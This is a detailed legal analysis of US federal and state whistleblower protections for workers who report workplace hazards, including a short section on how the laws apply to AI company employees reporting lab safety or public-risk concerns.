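A formal request for an OSHA inspection is a complaint "under" the Act, but complaints "related to" the Act are a much larger group. OSHA's regulation *Complaints under or related to the Act* makes this group as broad as the Act's purposes. It includes complaints to any federal agency that can regulate or investigate workplace safety and health, and complaints about working conditions to state and local agencies. OSHA tells its investigators that fire, health and police departments qualify, and that oral complaints count the same as written ones.

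Section 11(c) also protects good-faith complaints to the employer, since the Act would work badly if workers were afraid to raise problems with the people who can fix them. It covers even managers and safety officers whose job is to raise such problems. Otherwise a company could fire its safety engineer over an unwelcome report and argue that writing reports was part of the job. Unlike many state statutes, section 11(c) does not require a worker to go to a supervisor or the government first.

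OSHA also treats telling the news media about an unsafe workplace as protected activity, relying on *Donovan v. R.D. Andersen Construction Company*, a 1982 decision by a federal trial court in Kansas. Section 11(c) protects an employee who has "caused to be instituted" a proceeding under the Act, and under the Code of Federal Regulations (2005) it is enough to set in motion other people's activities that result in one. A newspaper story that prompts an inspection easily fits this description. A story that nobody acts on fits less well, although OSHA does not ask its investigators to make that distinction. One trial court's decision is also weak support for OSHA's position. For complaints on social media, OSHA tells investigators to consult the Labor Department's lawyers. The rule is still more generous than the pending federal AI whistleblower bill.

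### How the general duty clause supports the right to speak

The OSH Act does not expressly give employees a right to tell a supervisor that something is dangerous. In its Desk Aid, OSHA derives this right from the employer's duty to obey specific standards, the employer's duty under the general duty clause to keep the workplace free of recognized hazards, and the employee's own duty to follow the rules. OSHA reasons that communication about safety is "essential to the effectuation of these provisions". It adds that one of the Act's stated purposes is to encourage employers and employees to reduce the number of hazards.

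The general duty clause makes serious hazards part of the Act's subject matter whether or not OSHA has written a rule about them. If the right to report hazards came only from the duty to obey specific standards, an employer could fire a roofer for complaining about the heat and argue that the complaint was unrelated to the Act because OSHA has no heat standard.

Section 11(c) might protect these reports even without the general-duty clause. The Act's purposes refer to hazards, not violations, so a court could well decide on that basis alone that a complaint about heat is "related to" the Act. OSHA also treats the protected subject as wider than the clause. One of its examples is a worker who complains that a leaking break-room ceiling could make someone slip, and the example does not depend on how serious the fall would be. But an enforceable duty is a stronger basis for a legal right than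 a general statement of purpose, so the clause makes it much harder to argue that a report of a deadly but unregulated hazard is unrelated to the Act.

### A complaint can succeed where a citation would fail

To uphold a citation under the general duty clause, the Labor Department must prove all four elements of a violation. In a retaliation case, OSHA tells investigators to look instead for protected activity, an employer that knew or suspected it, an adverse action such as a firing, and a causal link between the activity and the action. The complainant generally needs only a good-faith, reasonable belief that there was a violation or, depending on the statute, a hazard.

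Under section 11(c), the general-duty clause widens the range of subjects a complaint can be about, and the complaint can be protected even if no breach occurred. The clause would help a worker differently under a law that protects only reports of violations.

Several of the citations that failed in court show the difference. National Realty avoided its fine because the government had not shown what the company should have done to stop people from riding on loaders. If a laborer had complained about the riding a month before O. C. Smith died and been fired for it, the company could not have used that gap in the evidence as a defense. In 2006 OSHA could not prove that brighter clothing would make letter carriers safer in the dark. A carrier who asked for such clothing would still have been raising a safety concern, and section 11(c) has covered the Postal Service since 1998.

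A worker who blames the wrong company is also protected. OSHA covers concerns about the working conditions of another employer's workers, such as when a safety consultant raises concerns about a client's site or a general contractor's safety manager raises them about a subcontractor's crew. An employee of TCP Specialists who reported the corroded pipe at the Texas gas well would not have needed to know which company was in breach.

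Section 11(c) is most useful to a worker who is the first to suspect a new hazard, which the general-duty clause does not yet cover. For example, a laboratory technician might notice that several colleagues have developed the same rash and reasonably suspect a new solvent. If the technician reports this, the report is a complaint about health at work, and it remains protected even if the suspicion turns out to be wrong.

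In 2025, OSHA proposed exempting some inherently risky work from the general-duty clause. If OSHA adopts the proposal, a whale trainer in Orlando who objects to close contact may no longer be reporting a violation. A trainer fired for the objection would probably still have a section 11(c) claim, because the objection would still be about safety at work. But the employer could then argue that OSHA itself had put the subject outside the Act.

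Section 11(c) protects only complaints made in good faith, so someone who invents a hazard to embarrass a manager gets no protection. It is less clear whether a sincere but far-fetched complaint is protected, because the regulation on complaints to employers mentions only good faith, while the investigators' manual also requires the belief to be reasonable. The difference does not matter for a worker with some evidence, such as a photograph or an instrument reading.

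### A threatening boss and an eye clinic

OSHA has no specific standard on workplace violence, so a worker who reports it has to rely on the Act's general terms. One such worker was employed by Duane Thomas, who owned a company that installed docks on Marco Island, Florida. According to The Employment Law Group's *Department of Labor Files Suit against Florida Construction Company for Terminating Employee*, the Labor Department alleged that from December 2009 Thomas made sexual comments and advances, yelled at employees, made physically threatening gestures and withheld paychecks. The worker confronted Thomas about this, and on February 25, 2011, he complained to OSHA that Thomas had retaliated against him for doing so.

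*Employee fired for reporting workplace violence* (2013), a report in the trade magazine ISHN, describes what followed. Thomas received notice of the complaint on March 18. Five days later he had computer passwords changed to lock the man out of the company's files, and fired him. OSHA found that the complaint had merit, and the department sued Thomas and his company in federal court for back wages, compensatory and punitive damages, and "front pay", which replaces future wages when returning to the job is not realistic.

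Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, called the alleged unsafe conditions "a bit unusual" in *Cussing out your employee may get you sued by OSHA* (2013). They fit the general duty clause poorly, because yelling and withholding pay are unlikely to kill anyone, and a citation would have had to rest mainly on the threatening gestures. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission did not decide that the clause covered workplace violence until March 2019, according to *Employers May Be Cited for Workplace Violence Incidents* (Deffebach, Kapoor and Levenson, 2019). The Commission described the hazard in that case as the risk that a client with a history of violence would assault Integra Health Management employees at face-to-face meetings.

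The department did not need a citation to sue Thomas. It had to show that the man had complained about a danger at work and that Thomas had fired him for it. The man's OSHA filing was itself a complaint under the Act. If that filing led to the firing, as the five-day gap suggests, Thomas would have broken the law even if his earlier behavior was merely unpleasant. These were the government's allegations, and a government lawsuit is better evidence of how the Labor Department reads section 11(c) than of how a judge would.

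A judge did rule on a similar question in the case of Jenna Coolman, a technician at an eye clinic in Amsterdam, New York. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Complaint* (2022) accused the clinic and its owner, Dr. David Kwiat, of refusing to follow federal health guidance and state rules on masks, distancing and hygiene during the COVID-19 pandemic. The measures it cited came from health agencies, not from an OSHA standard. Coolman complained repeatedly to her supervisor and then, in December 2020 and January 2021, to the state health department. In late February the health department called the clinic, and Kwiat fired her the same morning.

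In July 2023, Judge Anne Nardacci denied Kwiat's request to dismiss the case (Nardacci, 2024, *Memorandum-Decision and Order*). In August 2024 she ruled that the firing was illegal. According to HRMorning's *Employee Fired Over Safety Concerns*, Kwiat had argued that he fired Coolman for making a false report. The court rejected this because there was evidence that Coolman believed in good faith that the clinic was breaking safety rules. She was still protected even though the missing masks endangered patients as well as staff.

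### Proving that the complaint cost the worker the job

Kwiat made the case easy because, by the department's account, he admitted to both Coolman and OSHA that he fired her for going to the state. Most employers don't admit this, so the department usually has to prove what the employer knew and why it acted.

An employer's suspicion that a worker reported a hazard is enough to meet section 11(c)'s knowledge requirement. If OSHA tells a plant that someone has complained about the welding area, and the manager fires the only welder on suspicion of complaining, OSHA treats the welder as protected even if someone else complained. Investigators may also infer that an employer knew of a complaint if the workplace is small, because people there tend to know who said what. If a senior manager approves a dismissal without knowing of the complaint, but a supervisor who knows of it recommended the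 dismissal out of hostility, OSHA attributes the supervisor's knowledge and motive to the company.

A worse shift, a threat or a bad reference can be retaliation, just as dismissal can. The test is whether the action might dissuade a reasonable employee from complaining, and under section 11(c) the action does not have to concern the job. After an employee of Tara Construction reported a serious injury and OSHA opened an investigation, the company and its chief executive prompted a police inquiry and helped immigration officers detain the employee, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. The department sued in February 2019, and in 2022 a jury awarded $650,000, including $600,000 in punitive damages.

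Causation is harder to prove. Section 11(c) forbids firing an employee "because" of a complaint, and since 2021 OSHA's regulation has required showing that the employer would not have acted but for the complaint. OSHA (2021) called the wording it removed that September outdated because the Supreme Court had read similar language in other laws to require but-for causation. Suppose a mechanic who often arrives late reports a faulty hoist. If the company would have fired the mechanic for lateness that week anyway, the report was not a but-for cause. If it had tolerated the lateness until the report, the firing is illegal, even though lateness was one of the reasons.

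Under the current regulation, OSHA does not require the complaint to have been the sole or even the primary reason. The regulation states the rule better than the investigators' manual, which adds a different test by saying that the complaint must have been "independently sufficient". The mechanic's report could satisfy the but-for rule by tipping the balance, even if it would not have been enough to get a punctual mechanic fired.

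Investigators look for evidence such as a short gap between the complaint and the firing, hostile remarks, lighter treatment of colleagues who did the same thing, or an explanation that keeps changing. Sixteen other whistleblower statutes that OSHA administers set an easier test for workers than section 11(c) does. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, a worker who reports corporate fraud need only show that the complaint contributed to the employer's decision. The employer then has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision anyway.

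### Refusing dangerous work

The law treats complaining about a task differently from refusing to do it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the OSH Act generally gives employees no right to walk off the job because conditions might be unsafe. They are supposed to tell the employer and, if that fails, ask OSHA to inspect. An employer may usually discipline someone who stops work instead.

OSHA made an exception for emergencies, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). Two maintenance workers at a Whirlpool factory in Ohio had refused to go out on a wire-mesh screen high above the floor. Less than two weeks earlier, a colleague had fallen through it and died. Whirlpool sent the two men home without pay for the rest of the shift and reprimanded them in writing. The Court reasoned partly that, because OSHA's inspectors cannot be in every workplace around the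 clock, a right to refuse helps give workers the safety that the general duty clause requires. OSHA cites this passage in the Desk Aid when it derives the right to speak up from the same clause.

OSHA breaks the exception down into five conditions, and a refusal must meet all of them:

1. The employee reasonably fears death or serious injury.
2. The employee refuses in good faith.
3. The employee has no reasonable alternative.
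4. There is too little time to have the danger removed through OSHA or a state safety agency.
5. Where possible, the employee has asked the employer to correct the danger, and the employer has not done so.

The fourth condition excludes many real hazards. When the pressure nearly doubled at the Texas gas well, a worker ordered to stand beside the pipe had no time to call an inspector. A mechanic at Henkels & McCoy who knew that nobody had tested the bolts on the company's derricks for years could have called OSHA at any point, so would have had trouble justifying a refusal to work unless something made the danger immediate. A complaint would have carried less legal risk, but it would have left the person under the boom in danger. The Supreme Court noted in *Whirlpool* that an employee who relies on the exception risks dismissal if a court later finds the refusal unreasonable.

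An employee whose refusal does not meet the five conditions can still win on other grounds, because the refusal often follows a complaint, which is protected separately. A dental assistant in Peoria, Illinois, complained about the risk of coronavirus infection, discussed it with co-workers and refused an assignment. The dentist agreed to a court judgment for $20,000 in back wages (U.S. Department of Labor, 2023). Because the parties settled, no court had to decide whether the refusal met the five conditions.

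### Thirty days to complain, and no lawsuit of one's own

An employee who suffers retaliation has 30 days to file a complaint with OSHA, and the agency ordinarily rejects later complaints. It can extend the period if, for instance, the employer hid or lied about the reason for the dismissal. Pursuing a union grievance or complaining to a different agency does not pause the deadline. A worker who spends six weeks trying to settle the matter through the union can lose the federal claim before learning that it exists. New York's whistleblower law gives workers two years to sue.

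The Act sets a 90-day deadline for deciding whether retaliation took place, but under the Code of Federal Regulations this is a goal that OSHA may miss. In the meantime, OSHA cannot order the employer to take the worker back. If OSHA dismisses the complaint, the worker has 15 days to ask OSHA for a review. If OSHA finds merit, the department's lawyers decide whether to take the case to federal court. Several newer statutes have a "kick-out" provision, which lets a complainant who has waited too long for a decision sue without the government, but section 11(c) does not.

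The government pays for the lawsuit, which helps a lot when a worker has just lost a paycheck. But even a worker with strong evidence may wait years. Coolman complained to OSHA the day after Kwiat fired her in February 2021. The court ruled in her favor three and a half years later, but it still had to decide how much she would get of the $773,931.77 the department sought.

In fiscal 2023, the latest year on OSHA's whistleblower data page as of May 2026, OSHA opened 2,309 section 11(c) cases, 71% of its new whistleblower cases. The table shows the results OSHA reported for cases it finished each year. The settlement figures combine two categories that OSHA counts separately.

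| Fiscal year | New cases | Cases finished | Found to have merit | Settled | Dismissed | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,870 | 1,757 | 20 | 490 | 870 | 377 |
| 2019 | 2,084 | 2,018 | 14 | 545 | 1,067 | 392 |
| 2020 | 2,539 | 2,137 | 20 | 624 | 1,082 | 411 |
| 2021 | 1,891 | 2,263 | 21 | 598 | 1,240 | 404 |
| 2022 | 2,148 | 2,094 | 18 | 511 | 1,157 | 408 |
| 2023 | 2,309 | 2,688 | 12 | 675 | 1,550 | 451 |

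OSHA dismissed 58% of the 2,688 cases it finished in 2023, up from 50% in 2018, and found merit in 12. The low merit count makes the program look worse than it is, because employers facing a strong case have good reason to settle before OSHA issues a finding. About a quarter of the cases ended in a settlement, but the figures do not show how much those workers received or how many got their jobs back. The figures also cover every kind of protected activity, including reports of injuries, so they cannot show whether workers who complain about hazards not covered by a specific standard do better or worse than others.

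OSHA's share of whistleblower work may soon change. A Labor Department proposal for fiscal 2027 would leave the agency with 76 people to handle retaliation cases under the OSH Act, about 67% of its present whistleblower staff, according to an article on JD Supra, a site where law firms publish. Such cases made up between 62% and 76% of new whistleblower cases from 2018 through 2023, so each investigator would have about as many cases as now, and the backlog would be no easier to clear.

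### Danger at work and danger to the public

Section 11(c) protects a worker who complains about workplace conditions to a public safety agency, such as a fire department, but not one whose complaint is only about the public. OSHA's regulation on complaints to agencies, section 1977.9(b), requires that they relate to conditions at the workplace and excludes those "touching only upon general public safety and health". Section 1977.9(c), on complaints to employers, also refers to occupational matters. This limit follows from the general duty clause and the rest of the Act, which protect people as employees.

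The word "only" is important because many dangers, such as those at Coolman's clinic, threaten both workers and the public. How a worker describes a danger can therefore decide the case. A nurse who warns that thin staffing endangers patients can bring the report within section 11(c) by truthfully adding that it also leaves staff alone at night with patients who have attacked them. Workers who don't know this rule may well leave out the part that would protect them, particularly if they are more worried about others than themselves.

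Employees of private AI companies have the same rights under section 11(c) as other private-sector employees. Suppose that an AI company runs a biology laboratory to test whether its model's instructions for growing dangerous organisms would work. A technician there reports that a safety cabinet leaks and that staff may be inhaling the organisms. Section 11(c) protects the report whether the technician makes it to a manager, OSHA or the county health department. The protection applies even if no specific standard covers the cabinet and the technician has no proof that anyone has fallen ill.

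Now suppose a colleague reads the test results and reports that the model gives a novice instructions good enough to start an epidemic, and that the company is about to release it anyway. Far more people are in danger, but section 11(c) does not protect this report, because the danger would come from strangers using the model elsewhere, not from a condition in the laboratory or office.

The colleague's argument that an epidemic would also kill the company's employees is weak, because it would kill them as members of the public. When the Supreme Court blocked OSHA's rule on vaccination and testing in 2022, it distinguished between dangers that come from a job and those that people face everywhere, and it put COVID-19 in most workplaces in the second group. The technician has a stronger argument because the leak would expose the staff first. Adding that the organism could escape and infect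 the neighbors does not weaken the technician's complaint.

Some reports about an AI model itself would probably qualify for protection. For example, an engineer might find that a model controlling machines in a customer's warehouse fails to stop them when someone steps in front. The workers in danger are employed by another company, but OSHA accepts complaints about other companies' workers. One of its examples is a chemical manufacturer's toxicologist who objects that the label on a hazardous product leaves out required information. The engineer's case is similar but not identical, because leaving information off the label would itself break a rule. Still, a machine that hits warehouse workers is plainly a hazard at work.

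This leaves out most of what the 2024 open letter on a right to warn was about, because the risks it listed are not conditions at anyone's workplace in OSHA's sense. Section 11(c) does not cover federal employees who test AI models for the government, but the Whistleblower Protection Act does, and it covers reports of dangers to the public. An engineer at a private company who wants to report the same danger has to rely on other laws, and in most states that means finding a law that the company has broken.

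## When state law protects only reports of violations

Most companies that develop frontier AI models have their headquarters in California, so an engineer who wants to report a dangerous model will probably have to rely on Labor Code section 1102.5 for protection. Before SB 53 passed, the Institute for Law & AI called it the most important whistleblower law for these workers. It covers employees in every industry, but only if they report a violation of law. California also requires employers to keep their workplaces safe, so the state is a good place to test whether reporting a serious hazard can count as reporting a violation of that general duty.

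### Who can report what under section 1102.5

*California Statutes § 1102.5* (Counsel Stack) protects workers who report to a government or law enforcement agency, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists. A safety engineer whose job is to write such reports has the same protection. The worker needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation. The section also protects employees who refuse to take part in breaking the law, for example by falsifying records, according to the law firm Setyan Law (2026).

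The reasonable-cause test can protect employees who are mistaken about the law as well as the facts. Contreras, a Green Thumb employee, thought that a difference in pay broke California's Equal Pay Act, which covers only differences based on gender, race or ethnicity. A jury found for him, but the trial judge threw out the verdict on his whistleblower claim because Contreras had misunderstood the Act. In December 2025 an appeals court reversed the judge, according to the law firm Horvitz & Levy. Manatt's *Reasonable—But Incorrect—Belief Can Support Whistleblower Claim in California* reports that the court agreed with the company that a worker cannot rely on a law that does not exist, but that Contreras had pointed to "some legal foundation for his suspicion".

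In 2026 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled against a Boeing employee in *Veto v. the Boeing Company* (Counsel Stack) because the employee's belief was not objectively reasonable. A worker therefore needs an actual law on which to base the belief, and a general safety duty fits almost any hazard at work.

Managers often know about a hazard before anyone complains. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that a report to someone who already knows about a violation still counts as a disclosure under the state's whistleblower law. The state had accused a nightclub owner of firing an employee who complained about three unpaid shifts, according to National Law Review's *California Supreme Court Adopts Broader Definition of “Disclosure” Under State Whistleblower Law*.

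An employer that violates section 1102.5 owes damages and a civil penalty of $10,000, and courts can award attorney's fees, according to the law firm Seyfarth's guide for employers, *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition*. The worker need only show that the report was a "contributing factor" in the employer's decision, which is easier than meeting the but-for test under section 11(c). The employer can avoid damages if it would have made the same decision without the report. The law firm Littler describes a 2023 verdict in which jurors found that an employee's protected activity had contributed to the Los Angeles sheriff's department's actions against him. They awarded him nothing because the department would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

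Confidentiality limits the protection of anyone who works with valuable technology. The California section has an exception for trade secrets (Justia, *2024 California Code*, 2024). It also forbids any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents protected reports, but the Institute for Law & AI thinks the same words in SB 53 would probably not cover a nondisclosure agreement that an employee signs individually.

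### California's own general duty

California Labor Code section 6400 requires every employer to provide employment and a workplace that are "safe and healthful" for the employees there. Sections 6401 to 6404 require employers to use reasonably adequate methods and do everything else reasonably necessary to protect employees' lives and health, and forbid them to send anyone to work in an unsafe place. Grodin (1982), in *Hentzel v. Singer Co*, a state appeals court decision, traced these provisions to a 1917 statute. As written, they are broader than the federal general duty clause because they do not limit the duty to recognized hazards or to hazards likely to kill or seriously injure.

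Section 6400 is a state statute, and section 1102.5 protects reports that a state statute has been violated. A California worker who has good reason to think a machine is unsafe therefore also has good reason to think the employer is breaking a statute, even if no safety order mentions the machine. The worker may also have some protection on a site that several companies share, because section 1102.5 defines "employer" to include the employers listed in section 6400(b), which identifies the companies the state can cite for a hazard at such a site.

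California workers often don't need this argument, because section 6310 protects safety complaints directly. The legislature copied its original text from section 11(c) in 1973, and a court then read it as covering only complaints to the state's labor enforcement agency. In 1977 the legislature added complaints to the employer. Grodin interpreted the section as protecting good-faith complaints about conditions the worker reasonably believes are unsafe, whether or not the employer is violating a standard. He contrasted it with section 6311, which at the time protected refusals to work only if the work would violate a standard or safety order.

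For hazards to employees, California already has danger-based protection, and the general duty mainly gives the worker a second claim with better remedies. For danger to anyone else, neither section 6310 nor section 6400 is enough. Jessica Delgado complained about conditions that affected employees and conditions that affected others. She had worked at a mental healthcare facility for nearly ten years when, after a change of management, she noticed dirty bathrooms, roaches in the kitchen and risks to residents. She also reported missed meal breaks. The facility's operator, Ali Baba Corp., suspended and then fired her after she said she would go to the state Labor Commissioner, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The commissioner cited the company in November 2024. Missed meal breaks and unsafe working conditions are easy to frame as Labor Code violations, but if she had complained only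 about the residents' safety, she would have needed a law that protects residents.

An AI engineer who reports that a model endangers the public has the same problem here as under section 11(c).

### When firing someone violates public policy

Judges have also created a claim, separate from the whistleblower statutes, for workers whose dismissal violates a clear public policy. In 1980 the California Supreme Court let a former Atlantic Richfield employee sue in tort after he said the oil company had fired him for refusing to join an illegal price-fixing scheme. The policy was easy to identify because price-fixing is a crime. In *Hentzel*, the question was whether a general duty to keep workplaces safe could also establish such a policy.

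Paul Hentzel, a senior patent attorney at the Singer Company in Sunnyvale, asked for a workplace reasonably free of tobacco smoke. He alleged that Singer moved him to a smokier area, that colleagues sat next to him and smoked to provoke him, and that the company left him out of meetings because he had asked for separate smoking and nonsmoking areas. Singer dismissed him in late 1979. The trial judge rejected his suit without hearing evidence, so the appeals court had to assume that his account was true.

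Grodin first noted that Singer might have had every right to refuse Hentzel's request about smoke, but the case was about whether it could fire him for making it. California had a long-standing policy of letting employees protest their working conditions, but Grodin was not sure that this policy was enough to support Hentzel's claim. The safety duty in sections 6400 to 6404 persuaded him. Employers can't correct hazards that workers are afraid to mention, so firing a worker for raising a reasonable concern would undermine the duty, whether the danger was to that worker or to others.

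Singer's best argument was that Hentzel had used the wrong procedure. Section 6310 covered his complaint, and its remedy was a filing with the Labor Commissioner within 30 days. When a legislature creates a right and a remedy together, that remedy is usually the only one. But the duty to provide a safe workplace was more than fifty years older than section 6310, and Grodin found no sign that legislators had meant to take away an existing claim. Hentzel could therefore bring his own lawsuit under the older duty after the 30 days had passed, which the newer and clearer statute did not allow.

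An employer's actual compliance with the law matters little to a claim like Hentzel's, as a later California decision shows. David McCoy, a piano tuner at Cal State Fullerton, sued to make the university protect him from second-hand smoke as well as it protected its books, plants and computers. He lost in 1989, when an appeals court ruled that the right to a "safe and healthful" workplace did not include a smoke-free one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Worker Denied Smoking Ban at Cal State*. Hentzel needed to show only that he reasonably thought the smoke was dangerous and that Singer fired him for objecting. After the McCoy ruling, a worker who relied on section 1102.5 would have been in a weaker position than Hentzel, because that section requires a reasonable belief that a law has been broken, and a court had just said that this law did not require smoke-free air.

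Courts have since applied the same policy to other dangers. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024) cites *Franklin v. Monadnock* (2007), which held that employers must provide a safe workplace and encourage employees to report credible threats of violence.

### An order to go to Bahrain

In 1997 Connecticut's Supreme Court cited Hentzel's case when it applied an employer's safety duty to a place the employer did not control. Gary Parsons taught helicopter maintenance for Sikorsky Aircraft, a division of United Technologies. In September 1990, weeks after Iraq invaded Kuwait, his supervisor told him to train a crew in Bahrain and live at a military base that the United States and its allies were using as a staging area for warplanes. The State Department was advising Americans to put off nonessential travel to Bahrain. Parsons refused in writing, and Sikorsky fired him within two hours.

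Parsons relied on two Connecticut statutes, according to FindLaw's *Parsons v. United Technologies Corporation*. One, first codified in 1902, requires employers to take reasonable care to provide a reasonably safe place to work. The other has almost the same wording as the federal general duty clause. The trial judge thought such laws could apply at most to Connecticut workplaces that the employer owned, controlled or maintained. The state's highest court disagreed, holding that the statutes forbid employers who do business in Connecticut to expose their employees to known hazards at work, wherever that work takes place.

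The court allowed the suit to go ahead without deciding whether the base had been dangerous. Parsons would still have to prove that the assignment posed an "objectively substantial risk" of death, disease or serious injury, and that the risk was not part of his job. His own fear would not be enough. This test is harder to meet than the one Grodin applied in California, where a reasonable belief was enough. The difference is fair because Hentzel only complained, while Parsons refused an order, and a mistaken refusal to work harms an employer more than a mistaken complaint.

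A dissenting justice accepted the policy but thought that Parsons had described no specific danger. In the successful earlier cases the justice found, the threat had always been clear and particular, as when workers in California refused to refuel an unsafe generator. The justice thought a travel advisory covering a whole region proved little, and doubted that Generals Powell and Schwarzkopf had failed to find a safe place in the Middle East for their planes. On this view, a general duty makes a dangerous condition unlawful only if the worker can say what the condition is, which would be a serious obstacle for anyone reporting a diffuse or unfamiliar risk.

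### New Jersey's requirement of a standard

New Jersey's whistleblower statute, the Conscientious Employee Protection Act, covers objections to conduct that the worker reasonably believes to be illegal, fraudulent or criminal, and to conduct "incompatible with a clear mandate of public policy" on public health, safety, welfare or the environment. Judges have narrowed this protection by requiring the worker's complaint to match a particular law or policy.

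An Atlantic City hotel workers' union fired Regina Dzwonar, a paid arbitration officer and elected board member, after she complained that the board did not read its minutes at membership meetings. A jury awarded her $84,000. Zazzali (2003), in *Dzwonar v. McDevitt*, wrote for the state Supreme Court that a worker does not have to prove a violation, or even describe facts that would amount to one if true. But before a jury can decide whether the worker's belief was reasonable, the judge must find a "substantial nexus", or close connection, between the conduct the worker reported and a law or public policy. Dzwonar lost because the federal labor law she cited guarantees union members equal rights to take part in meetings, not access to all of a union's information.

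Zazzali compared her case with that of a teacher who had complained about bad air in a school metal shop. State rules required such shops to have dependable ventilation and a minimum supply of outdoor air. The teacher had developed lung problems, and an expert testified that running the machines without individual ventilation hoods was unsafe. The court reinstated the jury's verdict for him.

The nexus test became much harder to pass in the case of James Hitesman. He was a nurse and shift supervisor at Bridgeway, a nursing home with about 145 patients. In January 2008 he noticed that many patients and several staff had respiratory or stomach symptoms. He told managers, then called the township, county and state health authorities under the name "Bill Yates". After he learned that a patient had died in the hospital, he gave a television station incompletely redacted records. Bridgeway fired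 him for talking to the media and disclosing the records. A jury found the firing illegal but awarded him no damages.

The New Jersey Supreme Court's *James Hitesman v. Bridgeway, Inc* (2014) took away even that verdict, by five votes to one. The majority required him to cite an authority that governs the employer and separates acceptable from unacceptable conduct. Hitesman had cited the American Nursing Association's code of ethics, Bridgeway's employee handbook and its statement of residents' rights. Under the ethics code, nurses were to report poor care, but the code offered "no standard by which such a deficiency can be ascertained". In the handbook, Bridgeway promised to obey the law but set no rule on infections, and the statement of rights covered matters such as choosing a doctor.

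New Jersey had regulations on infection control in nursing homes, but Hitesman did not put them in evidence or in his proposed jury instructions. Justice Albin argued in dissent that this was a technicality, since Hitesman had testified repeatedly about "standard precautions" that he said came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the state health department. The majority replied that he had never identified the documents, so neither Bridgeway nor the jury had a standard for judging Bridgeway's conduct.

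A general-duty clause would satisfy half of this test, since it binds the employer and is plainly law. It is less clear whether it separates acceptable from unacceptable conduct. The majority quoted an earlier ruling that public policy deals with principles and "not minutiae", which favors broad duties. It also quoted decisions that demand a "high degree of public certitude" and reject anything vague or unsettled. A worker who cites only the duty to keep people safe could easily lose because that duty is too vague. The worker's chances improve with evidence of what the duty requires in practice, such as a manufacturer's manual or CDC guidance.

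The court has accepted such combinations of general and specific sources. A Mobil employee who objected to benzene in gasoline had relied on American and Japanese rules on benzene, an industry guideline and New Jersey's product liability laws. The product liability laws are about as general as a general-duty clause, but the other sources gave the court a definite standard for judging the gasoline.

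Recent cases follow the same pattern. *NJ Panel Revives Ex-Group Home Worker's Whistleblower Suit* (Baranauckas, 2025) reports that on April 21, 2025, an appeals court revived a claim by Sharon Hussain, a group home manager. She had complained that the home had too few staff, and that they did not know how to check residents' blood sugar and learned mostly from videos. The court pointed to a section of the state's administrative code on training such staff, according to Rabner Baumgart Ben-Asher & Nirenberg's *NJ Appellate Court Reinstates Whistleblower and Retaliation Claims Following Early-Stage Dismissal*. In contrast, an employee who complained about a vehicle maintenance practice called "Paper PMs" lost because no safety rule or clear policy applied to it, according to Capehart Scatchard's *Workplace Disputes Do Not Necessarily Lead to a Conscientious Employee Protection Act*. There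 was also no testimony that a vehicle had left the premises in an unsafe condition.

### New York before 2022

Until January 2022, section 740 of New York's Labor Law still required an actual violation, the rule that had defeated the physicist Frank Bordell's claim. The violation also had to create a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A general safety duty could help a worker meet the first requirement but not necessarily the second, because a hazard to employees is not always a hazard to the public.

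The old rule was less strict at the start of a lawsuit. A worker's complaint had to identify the employer's practice but not the law it broke, according to a ruling published by FindLaw. In *Lawlor v. Wymbs*, a 2023 opinion on the New York courts' website, an appeals court let a claim about missing COVID-19 precautions go forward. The judges reasoned that indoor gatherings without masks, before vaccines existed, endangered employees, their families and anyone else they met. A worker could get this far by relying on a vague duty, but later had to prove that the employer had breached it.

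A hotel fired an employee named Spiegel after he complained that windows without safety bars stood wide open, that flammable materials blocked a fire exit, and that the hotel had no permits for construction work. He could not prove an actual violation, even though all these conditions sound like obvious ones. Pospis Law's *First Department Reverses Dismissal of NY Labor Law § 740 Whistleblower Claim* (2024) reports that an appeals court saved his claim in October 2024 only by retroactively applying the amended law, which had changed the test.

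Section 200 of New York's Labor Law also imposed a general duty to provide a safe worksite, but it did not protect a staff accountant who sued after a co-worker allegedly assaulted her. The court held that the section protects construction workers and that she was not one, according to Pospis Law's *Whistleblower Claim, Based on Alleged Co-Worker Assault, Dismissal Affirmed* (2023). Her section 740 claim also failed, because an assault by a colleague is not an activity, policy or practice of the employer.

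### What makes a broad duty succeed as the cited law

A broad duty is most useful to a worker who needs only a reasonable belief in a violation and whose report concerns a danger to the people the duty protects. It is least useful where the worker must prove the breach. Its usefulness is in between in courts that require a definite standard, where the result may depend on what else the worker can cite.

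Suppose a mechanic at Henkels & McCoy had been fired for reporting that nobody was testing the bolts on the company's derricks. In California the report would be a safety complaint under section 6310. It would also be a report of a violation under section 1102.5, because section 6400 requires safe equipment even if no specific standard mentions the bolts. In New Jersey the mechanic's case would be stronger with the manufacturer's manual in evidence along with the federal general duty clause, because the manual's instruction to test the bolts every year would give the court a standard.

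A Connecticut mechanic who refused to work under the boom would have to prove that it posed an objectively substantial risk. Evidence that the bolts had been tight enough did not help the company against the citation, but it could seriously weaken the mechanic's claim. In New York before 2022, even a mechanic who only reported the hazard would have had to prove the violation, which OSHA proved only with the resources of a government agency. The mechanic would also have had to show that a falling boom endangered the public and not just the crew.

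## Broad safety duties in mine, road and rail law

Congress never gave miners a general-duty clause, but miners who report hazards have stronger protection than section 11(c) gives most private workers. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 (the Mine Act) prohibits punishing a miner for reporting an "alleged danger", so the miner need not identify a violation. Truck and bus drivers' complaints must concern a violation, so much of their protection depends on how broadly the Department of Transportation has written its safety rules. Railway workers can refuse some dangerous work without citing a rule, but only in near-emergencies.

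### A hazard in a mine can be lawful

The Labor Department's Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) does for mines, quarries and cement plants what OSHA does for most other workplaces. According to *Bambi vs. Godzilla?* (2025), a lawyer's column in the trade magazine North American Mining, the main legal difference is that a mine commits no violation if no standard covers a hazard, or if the mine complies with the standard that does, even if the inspector thinks miners are in danger.

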